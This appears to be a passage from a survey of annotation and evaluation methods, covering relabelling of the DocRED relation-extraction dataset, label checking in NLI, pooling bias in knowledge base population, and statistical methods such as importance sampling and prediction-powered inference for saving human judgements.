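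Two annotators judged whether each suggested relation followed from the document, and a third settled disagreements. The first round had an average of 11.9 suggestions per document, and the annotators accepted 79.0% of them. The 1,000 documents meant for evaluation went through a second round with an average of 14.1 further suggestions each, of which the annotators accepted 42.6%. The researchers then applied logical rules to add relations that followed from existing ones, such as the reverse of a sibling relation.

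The evaluation documents ended up with an average of 34.7 relations, up from 12.3 and almost the same as the 34.5 in the from-scratch labels. This took about 25.5 decisions per document instead of 36,480. By both counts, DocRED was missing nearly two thirds of the relations.

Re-DocRED's success is consistent with the finding that reviewers rarely add anything themselves. Its annotators only judged suggestions, and the dataset grew because the three systems produced more suggestions and rules added other relations. A relation that all three systems missed could be added only by a rule.

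Using these systems to suggest labels could also have favoured them in later tests, as it favoured the parsers in the treebank experiment. Tan and colleagues retrained and tested their three systems on the new labels, along with a fourth, JEREX, that had not suggested any. The three gained 14.2 to 14.4 points of F1, and JEREX gained 13.6. Any advantage from suggesting labels was therefore probably small, although all four systems are similar enough that they may miss the same relations.

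### Which labels were more accurate

Tan and colleagues also examined the 96 documents that the two experts had labelled, and compared what each method had added to DocRED.

| | From scratch | Re-DocRED |
|---|---|---|
| Relations added | 2,057 | 2,067 |
| Judged wrong | 293 | 76 |
| Precision of the additions | 85.8% | 96.3% |

Some of the experts' errors were surprising. An article about a school lists former pupils with their years of attendance, such as "Louis Deacon (1991 - 1995)", followed by a description of his rugby career. The from-scratch labels give 1991 as his date of birth and 1995 as his date of death. Jumping to conclusions in this way accounted for 22.1% of the errors. Another 19.0% came from relying on general knowledge instead of the text, such as recording that Iași is in Moldavia when the article doesn't establish it.

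The largest named category of error, at 25.5%, was misunderstanding a relation's definition, and some of these cases are debatable. For example, the experts labelled the architect David Chipperfield as the "creator" of several museums. Tan and colleagues count this as wrong because Wikidata has a separate "architect" relation. But Wikidata's definition allows "creator" where no more specific relation exists, and DocRED's list doesn't include "architect" or any other more specific relation. Counting every error in this category as correct would raise the precision of the from-scratch additions only to about 89%.

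The experts also missed relations. By these judgements, they added 1,764 correct relations and Re-DocRED added 1,991, so the experts must have missed at least 227. The true number is probably higher, because Re-DocRED is unlikely to contain every correct relation the experts found. A more direct measure would be the number of DocRED labels that the experts missed when working on their own, but Huang and colleagues don't report it.

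However, the Re-DocRED researchers were judging their own labels against a rival's, and they probably interpreted the relation definitions the same way their annotators did. A fairer test would mix the additions from both datasets and have independent judges rate them without knowing which dataset each came from.

The rules also make the review method look better at finding relations than it was. In the evaluation documents, annotators accepted an average of 15.7 new relations and the rules supplied another 6.7. If the same proportions held in these 96 documents, review alone added about 1,450 relations, fewer than the 1,764 correct ones the experts added. The rules take almost no effort to apply and could have added relations to the experts' labels too.

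The evidence supports criticism of both methods. DocRED's annotators added almost no relations that the machines had not suggested. The experts found many of those relations, but they also missed some and recorded others that the text did not support, even though two people labelled every document and discussed their differences. The 96.3% precision for reviewed suggestions is encouraging but needs an independent check.

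### What each method costs

Tan and colleagues also give the most direct cost comparison of the two methods for this task:

| Method | Price per document | Time per document |
|---|---|---|
| Labelling from scratch | 48 yuan | 40 minutes |
| One round of review | 7.8 yuan | 10 minutes |
| Two rounds of review | 15.8 yuan | 15 minutes |

At these rates, Re-DocRED's 3,053 training documents and 1,000 evaluation documents would cost about 40,000 yuan and take 760 hours. Labelling them all from scratch would cost about 195,000 yuan and take 2,700 hours.

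The cost figure for annotating from scratch may even be too low. Huang and colleagues paid their experts 100 yuan an hour. If each expert spent half an hour on a document, two experts would cost 100 yuan per document, not counting time for discussion.

But the review prices exclude the earlier annotation of DocRED, on which Re-DocRED was built. DocRED's labels supplied about 42% of Re-DocRED's final relations and trained the systems that suggested most of the others. DocRED's annotators had reviewed about 27.7 suggestions per document, slightly more than in Re-DocRED's two rounds combined. If that review cost about the same per suggestion, including it would bring the price to roughly 33 yuan per document. Review would then be about a third cheaper than annotating from scratch, instead of two thirds.

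The second round of review also found fewer relations for the money. The first round cost 7.8 yuan per document and added 9.4 relations, or 0.83 yuan each. The second cost 8 yuan and added 6.0, or 1.33 yuan each. That is almost as much as labelling from scratch, which cost 48 yuan per document and produced about 31 correct relations, or about 1.55 yuan each, counting all of DocRED's relations as correct.

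For a large training set, review is more practical. For a test set, a project could review most of the documents and label a random sample from scratch to estimate how many relations the review missed. The 96 documents were enough to show that DocRED's labels were seriously incomplete. All these prices are for labels that can also be used to score later systems.

### Relabelling with language models

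Later projects used language models to look for relations that Re-DocRED still lacked. Li, Jia and Zheng (2023), in *Semi-automatic Data Enhancement for Document-Level Relation Extraction with Distant Supervision*, suspected that the three systems that suggested relations for Re-DocRED missed the same kinds of relations as DocRED because they were trained on it. Li et al. asked GPT-3.5 to list relations in its own words, then used a second model to match each one to a relation type. Two crowd workers checked each result, and a third settled disagreements. The workers accepted 71.3%, which added 2,078 relations to Re-DocRED's 500 test documents and produced a new test set called DocGNRE.

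A strong system trained on Re-DocRED found 71.7% of the relations in Re-DocRED's test set but only 2.2% of the new ones. The difference partly follows from the design, since similar systems had already suggested the relations they were good at finding. For the same reason, a test set built from their suggestions could not have revealed the weakness. GPT-3.5 had very different gaps, and with the matching step it found only 5.8% of the relations in Re-DocRED.

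The new labels also improved the score of the method that had suggested them. Its precision was 24.5% against Re-DocRED and 72.7% against DocGNRE, which included the method's accepted suggestions. Much of this gain may be deserved, but Li and colleagues don't report how often the crowd workers accepted wrong relations, so it is uncertain how much.

Heng, Tong and Wong (2026) made a larger expansion in *Re2-DocRED*. They used two Llama models to test possible relations against detailed conditions. For "composer", for example, the subject had to be a musical composition and the object a person. Five of the researchers' colleagues then checked the relations that passed, and a relation entered the dataset only if all five accepted it. Agreement among the five was high, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.88.

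| Test labels | Relations per document | Main source of the new labels |
|---|---|---|
| DocRED | 12.3 | Wikidata and early models |
| Re-DocRED | 34.9 | Three stronger systems and logical rules |
| DocGNRE | 39.1 | GPT-3.5 |
| Re2-DocRED | 58.5 | Llama models and more logical rules |

Most of the last increase, 49.9% over DocGNRE's labels, came from rules. The Llama suggestions that people had checked added only about 11.5%. Rules alone multiplied the number of "point in time" labels by more than 11. An increase that large in one relation type looks more like a change in what counts as a relation than the recovery of facts that earlier annotators missed. The claim that DocRED lacked about two thirds of all relations therefore depends on which definition of a relation is used.

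Measured recall fell again as the number of labels grew. AutoRE, a system trained on Re-DocRED, had a recall of 48.3% on Re-DocRED's test set, 43.5% on DocGNRE and 29.8% on the largest version of Re2-DocRED. Its precision rose slightly, from 65.6% to 68.6%. Heng and colleagues describe human checking as time-consuming but still consider it necessary.

### When deleting true relations raises the score

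Incomplete labels can also favour one kind of system over another. In *When Does Consistency Pay Off?*, Sun (2026) had GPT-5.2 extract relations from 998 DocRED documents using several methods, and scored the same outputs against DocRED and Re-DocRED. In one method, Self-Refine, the model criticised and revised its own answer. In another, a program pointed out relations that were missing according to logical rules, for example when a marriage was recorded in only one direction.

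| Method | F1 on DocRED | F1 on Re-DocRED |
|---|---|---|
| Single answer, no revision | 29.8% | 28.6% |
| Self-Refine | 32.9% | 27.2% |
| Revision with rule feedback | 29.4% | 29.6% |

Self-Refine ranked first of eight methods on DocRED and fifth on Re-DocRED, while rule feedback moved from fifth to first. Revision raised Self-Refine's score by 2.7 points on DocRED and lowered it by 1.7 on Re-DocRED. It deleted 6,942 relations from the first answers, of which 14% were in the DocRED labels and 31% were in the Re-DocRED labels. Scoring against DocRED therefore counted about 1,190 deletions of apparently true relations as corrections. Nearly half of the gain on DocRED came from fewer unrecognisable entity names, which has little to do with finding relations.

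*When Model Rankings Move Without Model Change* (Lu, Zhu and Li, 2026) reports a smaller comparison in which switching to Re-DocRED's labels turned a clear difference between two systems into a near tie.

Omissions can also mislead developers who train a model to maximise its score. Sun used reinforcement learning to train a smaller model against DocRED's labels, and its F1 on DocRED rose by 2.5 points. The model had learned to propose 18% fewer relations, and about 20% of those it dropped were in Re-DocRED. The gain disappeared on Re-DocRED's labels. Checking the model's final output would not have revealed the problem, because checkers would not have seen the relations it no longer proposed.

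## Natural language inference: the same people labelling and then checking

In most of the comparisons so far, one group of people wrote the labels and another reviewed them, so part of any difference could come from who was in each group. In one natural language inference (NLI) study, the same four annotators did both jobs on the same items.

An NLI item has two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis. The reader assumes the premise is true and decides whether the hypothesis is then true (entailment), false (contradiction) or undetermined (neutral). In one item, the premise describes an author who began with hunches about what can go wrong in agency management and about what evidence would support or contradict them. The hypothesis is that the hunches weren't realistic. Neutral is defensible because the premise doesn't mention how realistic they were, but so is contradiction, since someone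 who knows what evidence to look for probably has sensible hunches.

Hong, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Agree, Disagree, Explain*, compared how two groups of four annotators labelled this item. Three annotators in one group chose contradiction and three in the other chose neutral, so a majority vote would have given the two groups different reference labels. Two annotators gave much the same reason, that the premise doesn't settle the matter, but one chose neutral and the other chose contradiction.

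### Two rounds, at least a month apart

For *VariErr NLI* (2024), Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues drew 500 items at random from ChaosNLI, where 100 crowd workers had labelled each item. Earlier annotators had disagreed on all of these items, so they are more contentious than NLI items in general. The four annotators were the paper's first author and master's students in computational linguistics.

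In the labelling round, annotators chose one or more labels for each item and wrote a one-sentence explanation for each label, producing 1,933 explanations. The idea of having people explain their own choices came from Jiang, Tan and de Marneffe (2023), *Ecologically Valid Explanations for Label Variation in NLI*. Annotators averaged only about 1.2 labels on the items they felt able to label.

In the checking round, at least a month later, each annotator saw all the labels and explanations for an item, without names, and judged whether each explanation made sense for its label. They also judged their own explanations, which they may not have recognised. The four annotators each judged all 1,933 explanations, giving 7,732 judgements.

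Each annotator spent about 26 hours labelling and 15 hours checking, or roughly three minutes per explanation written and 28 seconds per explanation checked. But every annotator checked everyone's explanations, so checking an item still took more than half as long as labelling it.

| | Entailment | Neutral | Contradiction | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explanations written | 554 | 977 | 402 | 1,933 |
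| Later approved by the author | 84.3% | 93.8% | 81.8% | 88.6% |
| Approved by at least two of the other three | 80.5% | 87.9% | 73.6% | 82.8% |

Annotators thus withdrew their approval from about 11% of their own answers, and did so three times as often for contradiction as for neutral.

Weber-Genzel and colleagues don't report how often annotators accepted a label they had not chosen. The nearest figure is the 82.8% in the table, but it is probably too high because it includes approvals from people who had chosen the same label themselves. They released the individual judgements, so others can calculate the rate.

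### One item through both rounds

One premise is "Students of human misery can savor its underlying sadness and futility." The hypothesis is that these students "will be delighted to see how sad it truly is". The table shows what each annotator wrote and how all four then judged it.

| Author and label | Explanation, in brief | Annotator 1 | Annotator 2 | Annotator 3 | Annotator 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
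| Annotator 2, entailment | Savouring implies delight | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Annotator 1, neutral | Unclear whether they will be delighted | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Annotator 3, neutral | They may be delighted or tortured | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Annotator 4, contradiction | To savour is to understand, not enjoy | No | No | Unsure | No |

Annotator 1 first labelled the item neutral but later rejected the explanation for that label and accepted entailment. Annotator 4 dropped contradiction and accepted neutral. The annotators started with three different labels and ended evenly split between two.

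Nobody accepted more than one label for this item. In another, Tommy "brought the picture down with terrific force on his head", and the hypothesis is that Tommy hurt his own head. Annotators 1 and 2 chose only entailment. Annotator 3 chose both entailment and neutral, because "his" could refer to another man. When annotators 1 and 2 saw the neutral explanation, they approved it along with their own. Each label makes sense on one reading of "his", although strictly a hypothesis cannot be both certain and undetermined.

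A system that answered "neutral" here would match the original label of one of the four annotators, but three of the four would accept the answer when checking it. "Entailment" would get three out of four either way. The two answers therefore score equally under verification, but "entailment" scores higher against the reference labels.

### How two accurate methods can disagree

A checker can accept several answers to an item, while a writer usually records only one. Suppose 70 of 100 items have one acceptable label and the other 30 have two. A system always gives an acceptable label and picks at random when there are two. Perfect checkers would score it at 100%. Against references with one label per item, it would score 85% on average, because it would pick the other label on half of the 30 items. The 15-point gap appears even though the checkers make no mistakes and every reference is correct.

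Which score is better depends on the purpose. If a system only has to avoid unreasonable conclusions, 100% is the right score. If it has to predict how most readers will understand a sentence, the labels people choose unprompted matter more, because the acceptance rate can be high even when the system tends to choose unusual readings.

*Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) shows that when raters pick only one answer, we can't tell from their choices which answers they would accept. Suppose 60% of raters answer "yes" to a question and 40% answer "no". Each rater could find only one answer reasonable, in which case "no" is acceptable to 40%. The same result could occur if all of them find both answers reasonable and 60% happen to pick "yes", in which case "no" is acceptable to everyone.

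They recommend letting raters select every reasonable answer, or adding a "maybe" option for raters who find both "yes" and "no" reasonable. The response format can affect which automatic judge an evaluator picks. The paper's final version, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, reports that across 11 rating tasks, judges selected using single choices performed up to 31% worse than judges selected using all reasonable answers.

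However, letting annotators select several answers may not be enough. Annotators 1 and 2 could have added "neutral" to the Tommy item but accepted it only after someone else pointed out the ambiguity.

### Separating errors from legitimate disagreement

Weber-Genzel and colleagues count a label as an error if, in the checking round, no annotator approved their own explanation for it. When two or more labels remain, they treat the disagreement as legitimate. In the item about human misery, contradiction is an error, while entailment and neutral are both valid. Neutral remains because annotator 3 still approved it, although annotator 1 did not.

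The 500 items had 878 distinct labels, or 1.76 per item. By this definition, 129 of the labels (15%) were errors, which left 1.50 per item. The paper also reports that annotators identified errors in 188 items, but 129 wrong labels can affect at most 129 items. The 188 probably includes every item with at least one withdrawn explanation.

Other annotators often rejected the same labels that the original annotators had rejected. When the researchers ranked the labels by number of approvals from other annotators, fewest first, 47 of the first 100 were errors, compared with about 15 expected by chance. When they instead ranked the labels by how many of ChaosNLI's 100 crowd workers had chosen them, again fewest first, 35 of the first 100 were errors.

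Still, this definition misses any mistake that the annotator stands by, and it counts a change of mind as an error. The error rate also depends heavily on the annotator. In *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026) reanalysed the data with a statistical model that separates the effects of items and annotators. Their estimates imply that a typical annotator rejects about 7% of their own explanations, while annotators one standard deviation below and above reject about 2% and 21%. Differences between items explained almost none of the variation.

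Across all authors, whether an explanation was accepted also depended far more on who judged it than on who wrote it. The estimated acceptance rate for a typical item is about 90%. It falls to 76% with a judge one standard deviation stricter than average and rises to 97% with a judge one standard deviation more lenient. Varying the author by one standard deviation in either direction moves the rate only between 89% and 92%. These ranges are rough because there were only four annotators, but they suggest that changing the checker could alter a verification rate by more than many of the differences between systems.

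Chew and colleagues conclude that the annotators held different but coherent views of what was true. The evidence for this is weaker than the evidence that they differed in strictness. If annotators understood the items differently, particular pairs of annotators should tend to approve each other's explanations. There was some sign of this, but the variance for pairings was only 0.23, compared with 1.16 for judges and 0.94 for items. Two people can read a sentence the same way and still have different standards for whether an explanation "makes sense".

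Annotators did have different labelling habits, though. Hong and colleagues found that neutral made up 44% of one annotator's labels and nearly 60% of another's. *Fine-Grained Perspectives* (2026) uses such differences to train models to write explanations the way individual annotators would.

Agreement on labels, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.35 before checking. It rose to 0.50 when the researchers removed explanations that the annotators who wrote them had rejected, and to 0.69 when they kept only explanations that at least two other annotators approved. This is weak evidence that the labels improved, because removing answers that other people reject will usually raise agreement, whether or not those answers were wrong.

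### Whether explanations make weak labels persuasive

The annotators judged explanations as well as labels, and a well-worded explanation could lead them to approve a poor label. In one example, the premise is that a newspaper price for preprints "might be as low as 5 or 6 cents", and the hypothesis is that preprints can cost as much as $5. Annotator 2 chose contradiction and wrote, "The context says 5 or 6 cents, not $5." This is wrong because a minimum price doesn't rule out a higher one. Annotator 2 later rejected the explanation, but annotators 3 and 4, neither of whom had chosen contradiction, approved it. Both also approved the correct explanation, that the premise gives no maximum.

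Explanations can also expose bad labels. For the same item, annotator 4 had chosen entailment with the explanation "5 dollars for a piece of newspaper", and all four annotators rejected it. A weak explanation could also cause checkers to reject a good label, so explained labels could be accepted more or less often than labels alone.

Seeing all the explanations together probably made the annotators harder to persuade. *EVADE* (Zuo, Plank and Peng, 2025) is the closest test of this, but with language models, four of which wrote explanations for the VariErr items and then rated, from 0 to 1, how well each explanation supported its label.

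| Model | Each explanation alone | Beside the model's other explanations | Beside all four models' explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| Llama 70B | 0.85 | 0.65 | 0.64 |
| Qwen 7B | 0.71 | 0.57 | 0.38 |
| Qwen 72B | 0.83 | 0.73 | 0.70 |

Every model gave higher ratings when it saw one explanation at a time. People might do the same, and most verification studies show checkers only one answer. However, the models sometimes had to rate about 40 explanations at once, which Zuo and colleagues suggest may have overwhelmed the smaller models.

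VariErr had no group that judged labels without explanations, so it can't show how much the explanations raised or lowered acceptance. A direct test would randomly assign people to see the label alone, the label with its explanation, or the label beside explanations for rival labels. If some of the labels were deliberately wrong, researchers could measure how often people in each condition accepted a wrong label.

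### Language models as writers and validators

The annotators could judge only labels that one of them had chosen. Each of the 500 items had three possible labels, and the annotators never judged 622 of these 1,500 combinations. Language models can write explanations for the missing labels, but they also write them for bad labels. Three of the four models in *EVADE* explained all three labels on nearly every item.

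The researchers then had the models filter their own explanations, using cut-offs chosen partly to match human answers. In 11 of the 12 combinations of model and display, the models still accepted between 2.15 and 2.99 labels per item, while people accepted 1.50. Zuo and colleagues report that the models confirmed most of the labels that people had validated. However, a model that accepted every label would confirm all of them, even though people had validated only half of the labels it accepted. For a model that accepted 2.15 labels per item, people could have validated at most 70% of them. Some of the labels that only the models accepted may be correct ones that no annotator thought of, but the researchers did not ask people to judge them.

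GPT-4 did better when judging explanations that people had written. Of the 100 labels it rated most doubtful, 46 were errors according to the later judgement of the annotators who wrote the explanations. Using other annotators' approvals instead found 47. GPT-4 still gave the mistaken "5 or 6 cents, not $5" explanation a 0.9 probability of making sense. All these models are now outdated, and newer ones may be better at finding errors.

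Explanations from models can also help predict which labels people will choose. Chen, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *A Rose by Any Other Name*, gave GPT-4o a few human labels with explanations and had it predict how ChaosNLI's crowd workers had divided among the three labels. The error, measured by KL divergence (zero for a perfect prediction), was 0.187 with human explanations, 0.192 with GPT-4o's own, and 0.265 when the model saw only the item. Some of the improvement came from the human labels, but in a similar test with Llama 3, substituting explanations from unrelated items made the predictions clearly worse.

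One person also reviewed 1,581 of Llama 3's explanations. Predictions based on the explanations this reviewer did not approve were as good as those based on the approved ones, or slightly better. Chen and colleagues suggest that the unapproved explanations covered a wider range of views. The result is tentative because there was only one reviewer, but it fits the difference between acceptance and choice, since an explanation that one checker finds unconvincing may still describe how other people reached their answers.

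## Knowledge base population: the cost of judging each new system

Checking an answer usually takes less time than writing one, but annotators have to check the answers of each new system. Researchers in knowledge base population have measured how much work this takes and developed ways to reduce it.

Knowledge base population (KBP) means filling a database with facts from a large collection of documents. For example, if a news sentence describes Debbie Reynolds as an entertainer and as Carrie Fisher's mother, a system should record that Fisher is Reynolds's child, that Reynolds's title is "entertainer", and which passage supports each fact.

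In *Importance sampling for unbiased on-demand evaluation of knowledge base population*, Chaganty, Paranjape and colleagues (2017) paid crowd workers about $15 to label the facts in one document. At that price, labelling a collection of 90,000 documents would cost about $1.35 million. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology therefore pooled system outputs in its annual KBP competition. Annotators judged the facts that participating systems submitted about a set of test entities, and added others they found in a time-limited search of the documents. The judged facts then became the test set for later systems.

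### Pooling in document retrieval

Pooling comes from document retrieval, where Sparck Jones and van Rijsbergen described it in 1975. As Buckley, Dimmick and colleagues (2007) explain in *Bias and the limits of pooling for large collections*, several search systems answer the same query, and people judge only the top results from each, typically the first 100 documents. Any document outside the pool counts as irrelevant.

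A later system therefore loses credit for good documents that nobody judged. In 1998, Zobel measured this penalty by taking a system from the pool, deleting the relevant documents that it alone had contributed, and rescoring it. On two TREC collections, the average differences were 0.5% and 2.2%. Researchers treated differences of that size as noise, because changing assessors can move scores just as much. Zobel also found that the pools had missed many relevant documents, so recall scores based on them were probably too high.

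Buckley and colleagues found a much larger penalty in a 2005 collection of about a million news articles. One system built its queries from 250 words that were common in relevant documents from an older collection. It added 2,750 documents to the pool, including about 405 relevant ones that no other system contributed. Without those, its mean average precision, a measure of how well a system ranks relevant documents, would have fallen nearly a quarter, from 0.266 to 0.202. Most other systems favoured documents that contained the words of the topic's title, and the collection was so large that these documents filled the pool.

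Zobel's test cannot reveal this bias if all the systems in the pool work alike, because none of them finds much that the others miss.

### What a late KBP system loses

Suppose a pool contains three correct facts. A new system proposes two of them and a fourth correct fact that nobody submitted. Its true precision is 3/3 and its true recall is 3/4, but both are 2/3 when measured against the pool.

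Chaganty and colleagues applied Zobel's test to the 2015 KBP competition, in which 18 teams made 70 submissions. The table shows how much the top 40 submissions would typically have lost if their team had not taken part.

| Scoring rule | Median loss in precision | Median loss in recall | Median loss in F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official: the fact and its passage must both be right | 17.9 points | 17.0 points | 15.5 points |
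| Lenient: the passage does not matter | 2.3 points | 1.9 points | 2.1 points |

The official penalty is large because many passages can state the same fact, and a system gets no credit for citing a passage that nobody judged. Developers therefore often use the lenient rule. But this rule would accept the fact about Fisher and Reynolds from a sentence that only mentions them arriving together at an awards show. Even under the lenient rule, the penalty is larger than the biggest gap between neighbouring systems in the ranking (1.5 points) and the gain from a typical new method (about 1 point).

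The penalty falls mainly on unusual systems. One entrant only filtered other systems' output, so it had no unique facts to be penalized for. Chaganty and colleagues argue that the bias discourages new approaches and may have contributed to slow progress. The evidence for this effect on progress is indirect, since annotators judged every competition entrant's output and the penalty affected only work done between competitions.

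### Checking new output on demand

The researchers proposed judging a sample of each new system's output when it arrives:

1. At the start, crowd workers label the facts in a random sample of documents. This happens only once.
2. For each new system, the evaluator draws a random sample of its facts, just large enough to reach a chosen level of precision. Three workers read each passage and vote on whether it states the fact.
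3. The evaluator adds earlier judgements of facts that the new system also proposed, and weights all the judgements so that together they represent the new system's output.

The weighting method is importance sampling. Each judgement's weight is *p*/*q*, where *p* is the chance of drawing that fact from the new system's output and *q* is the chance of drawing it from the mixture of outputs that the evaluator sampled.

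For example, suppose an earlier system proposed 1,000 facts and workers judged 100 of them. A new system proposes 400 facts, half of which the earlier system also proposed. About 20 of the old judgements therefore cover shared facts. Workers judge 40 more facts from the new system, 20 shared and 20 unshared. The evaluator now has 40 judgements of shared facts and only 20 of unshared ones, although each group makes up half of the new output. If 36 of the shared facts and 12 of the unshared ones are correct, a plain average gives a precision of 80%. Counting each unshared fact twice gives the right estimate, 75%.

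Recall is the product of two shares:

recall = share of all true facts that any system found × share of those found facts that this system found

If all the systems together found 40% of the facts in the fully labelled documents, and the new system found half of those, its recall is 20%. In the entity-linking experiment, Ding and colleagues could estimate only the second share, because they had no fully labelled documents.

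In simulations with the 2015 data, scores from the pool were biased and the on-demand scores were not. Reusing earlier judgements narrowed the typical 90% confidence interval from 14 points to 6 for precision and to 8 for recall. The number of new judgements needed for each system also fell quickly as the evaluation covered more systems. *Unbiased Comparative Evaluation of Ranking Functions* (2016) had already recommended importance sampling for search systems, partly because it makes old judgements reusable.

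Checking a fact cost about $0.18, compared with $1.60 to find one by labelling whole documents. In a trial with three systems, the researchers paid about $2,000 to label 100 documents and about $150 to check 500 facts for each system. Checking in the trial therefore cost about $0.30 per fact, well above the $0.18 they give elsewhere. Evaluating all three systems took about two hours.

| System | Official precision | On-demand precision | Official recall | On-demand recall |
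|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules only | 47.6% | 74.7% | 11.0% | 5.8% |
| Rules and a simple classifier | 35.5% | 54.7% | 18.4% | 7.6% |
| Rules, classifier and neural network | 26.3% | 34.0% | 27.0% | 9.8% |

Both methods ranked the systems in the same order by F1, but recall was much lower under on-demand evaluation. One reason is that the labelled documents contained facts that no system had submitted. The two evaluations also sampled different entities, so facts missing from the pool may not explain the whole difference.

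Chaganty and colleagues call their estimates unbiased, but the term refers only to the sampling, so workers who wrongly accept a system's output can still inflate its estimated precision. By majority vote, three workers identified only about 78% of the entity mentions that experts found, so the "fully labelled" documents probably lack some facts. If systems tend to miss the same facts, their estimated recall will also be too high.

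### Combining human judgements with an automatic metric

A judgement of one system's output can be reused when another system proposes the same fact, but reuse is much harder for free text because two systems will rarely write the same summary. In *The price of debiasing automatic metrics in natural language evaluation*, Chaganty, Mussmann and Liang (2018) tried to reduce the number of human judgements by adding an automatic metric.

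Such a metric can be badly wrong on its own. The researchers collected 1,455 different answers to questions from MS MARCO, a dataset of web search questions, and compared them with the references using ROUGE-L, which measures shared word sequences. Workers accepted 1,100 of the answers, but 815 of these scored below 0.5. Workers accepted only 73.5% of the references. The researchers inspected 30 of the rejected references and agreed that about 95% were wrong.

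The metric can still show whether the answers that people judged were unusually easy. The evaluator runs the metric on every output, has people judge a random sample, and calculates

corrected score = human average − α × (metric average on the sample − metric average on all outputs)

where α is the covariance between the human and metric scores divided by the variance of the metric scores. Suppose people accept 75% of the sampled answers, and the metric averages 0.44 on the sample but 0.40 on all outputs. The sample was probably a little easier than the rest. If α is 0.5, the corrected score is 75% − 0.5 × 4 points = 73%.

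This is the control-variate method. Since it uses the metric only to adjust for the luck of the sample, a bad metric does not bias the score in any important way. It just saves little work. The saving depends on two quantities. The first, *ρ*, is the correlation between the metric and the average human judgement of each output. The second, *γ*, measures how much people disagree about the same output, relative to how much outputs differ in quality. Then

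judgements needed without the metric / judgements needed with it = (1 + *γ*) / (1 − *ρ*² + *γ*)

This is equivalent to saving a share *ρ*²/(1 + *γ*) of the judgements. For correctness on MS MARCO, *γ* was 0.95, so a metric with a correlation of 0.31, which ROUGE-L had for one system, would save about 5%, and a correlation of 0.5 would save 13%. Even a perfect metric would save only 51%, because it cannot remove disagreement between people. The researchers proved that no other unbiased method using the same metric can guarantee a larger saving.

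Across summarization and question answering, the actual savings were only 7% to 13%. The researchers suggest clearer human tasks as another way to save. Having workers edit a summary instead of rating it cut *γ* from 1.00 to 0.36, which by itself would reduce the number of judgements needed by about a third. But an edit cost $0.40 and a rating $0.15, so editing would still cost more overall.

### Prediction-powered inference

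Recent evaluations use a closely related method called prediction-powered inference (PPI), which statisticians introduced in 2023. It also corrects an automatic score with a small human-judged sample, and it gives a confidence interval for the result. Language models have largely replaced word-overlap metrics as automatic judges.

*Accelerating Unbiased LLM Evaluation via Synthetic Feedback* (Zhou, Song and Zanette, 2025) uses control variates to estimate how often people prefer one model's replies to another's. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (Gao, Sicilia and Shi, 2026) applies PPI to comparisons between translation systems. Both papers calculate the saving as the squared correlation between the automatic scores and the actual human judgements. This matches the 2018 formula, because disagreement between people already lowers that correlation.

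| Study | Automatic judge | Human judgements saved |
|---|---|---|
| Chaganty and colleagues | Word overlap or sentence similarity | 7% to 13% |
| Zhou and colleagues | Existing language models | Up to 12.2% |
| Zhou and colleagues | Models trained further on human preferences | Up to 24.8% |
| Gao and colleagues | Best metric on each of three 2022 translation datasets | 9.3% to 15.5% |

The savings are still small because the automatic judge has to predict human verdicts on individual outputs. Halving the number of human judgements requires a correlation of about 0.71 with those verdicts. BLEU, an older word-overlap metric, saved only about 1% of judgements on the same translation data.

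Using only the automatic judge would be cheaper, but the results can be very misleading. When Gao and colleagues compared translation systems using only GEMBA, a metric based on a language model, the 95% confidence intervals contained the true difference only about 30% of the time. With PPI, the intervals contained it close to 95% of the time. However, the usual PPI significance test can produce too many false positives when the human sample is small, so the researchers offer a permutation test for such cases.

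Having people judge the same sentences for both systems is simpler than using a metric, and often saved more judgements than any metric did. Judging different sentences for each system raised the variance of the estimated difference between the systems by 16% to 181%, depending on the dataset, so using the same sentences saves 14% to 64% of the judgements.

Better judges may not save much human labeling when evaluating the newest models. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) showed that if a judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, correcting its bias can at best halve the number of human labels needed. The paper also found that the savings in practice were smaller.

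Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation*, calculate how to divide a budget between people and an automatic judge. If *V* is the variance of the human verdicts and *E* is the average squared difference between the judge's verdicts and theirs, the best share of outputs to send to people is

√[(cost of judge / cost of person) × *E* / (*V* − *E*)]

Suppose people accept 80% of outputs, so *V* is 0.16, and a judge that costs a hundredth as much disagrees with them on 10%. People should then check about 13% of the outputs, and the evaluation costs about 27% less than human judgement alone for the same precision. If the judge disagreed with people on 16% or more, this method would save nothing. Sending people the outputs the judge is most likely to get wrong can save more, especially when some items are much harder than others.

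*Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) extends PPI to rankings in which earlier votes influence which models people compare next.

### When checking is cheaper than writing references

Suppose writing a reference costs *R* per test item, paid once, and checking costs *v* per new output. If *u* is the share of outputs that nobody has already judged, checking *k* systems costs *k*·*u*·*v* per item. Checking is therefore cheaper as long as

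*k*·*u*·*v* < *R*

With the KBP prices, *R* is $1.60 and *v* is $0.18. If systems never give the same answer, *u* is 1 and checking is cheaper for up to eight systems. In the question-answering study by Kamalloo and colleagues, however, 12 systems gave 3,612 answers to 301 questions, and only 1,490 of these were distinct, so *u* was 0.41. At the KBP prices, used here only for illustration, the costs would be:

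| Method | Calculation | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Check every answer separately | 3,612 × $0.18 | $650 |
| Write one reference per question | 301 × $1.60 | $482 |
| Check each distinct answer once | 1,490 × $0.18 | $268 |

Shared answers make checking the cheapest option here instead of the most expensive. They would also raise the break-even point from 8 systems to 21 if *u* stayed at 0.41. In practice, *u* is 1 for the first system and usually falls as more answers accumulate, but it stays close to 1 for long replies.

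For a popular benchmark, writing references is usually cheaper than checking outputs. With 100 systems, checking would cost less only if fewer than 9% of the outputs were new. Reviewing machine suggestions can also lower *R*, as it did for Re-DocRED.

The comparison covers only cost, and the two methods may not measure the same thing. An evaluator who wants to measure recall may also have to pay for both, as in the KBP trial, where the $150 per system was in addition to the $2,000 for labelled documents.

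### Reusing a stored judgement

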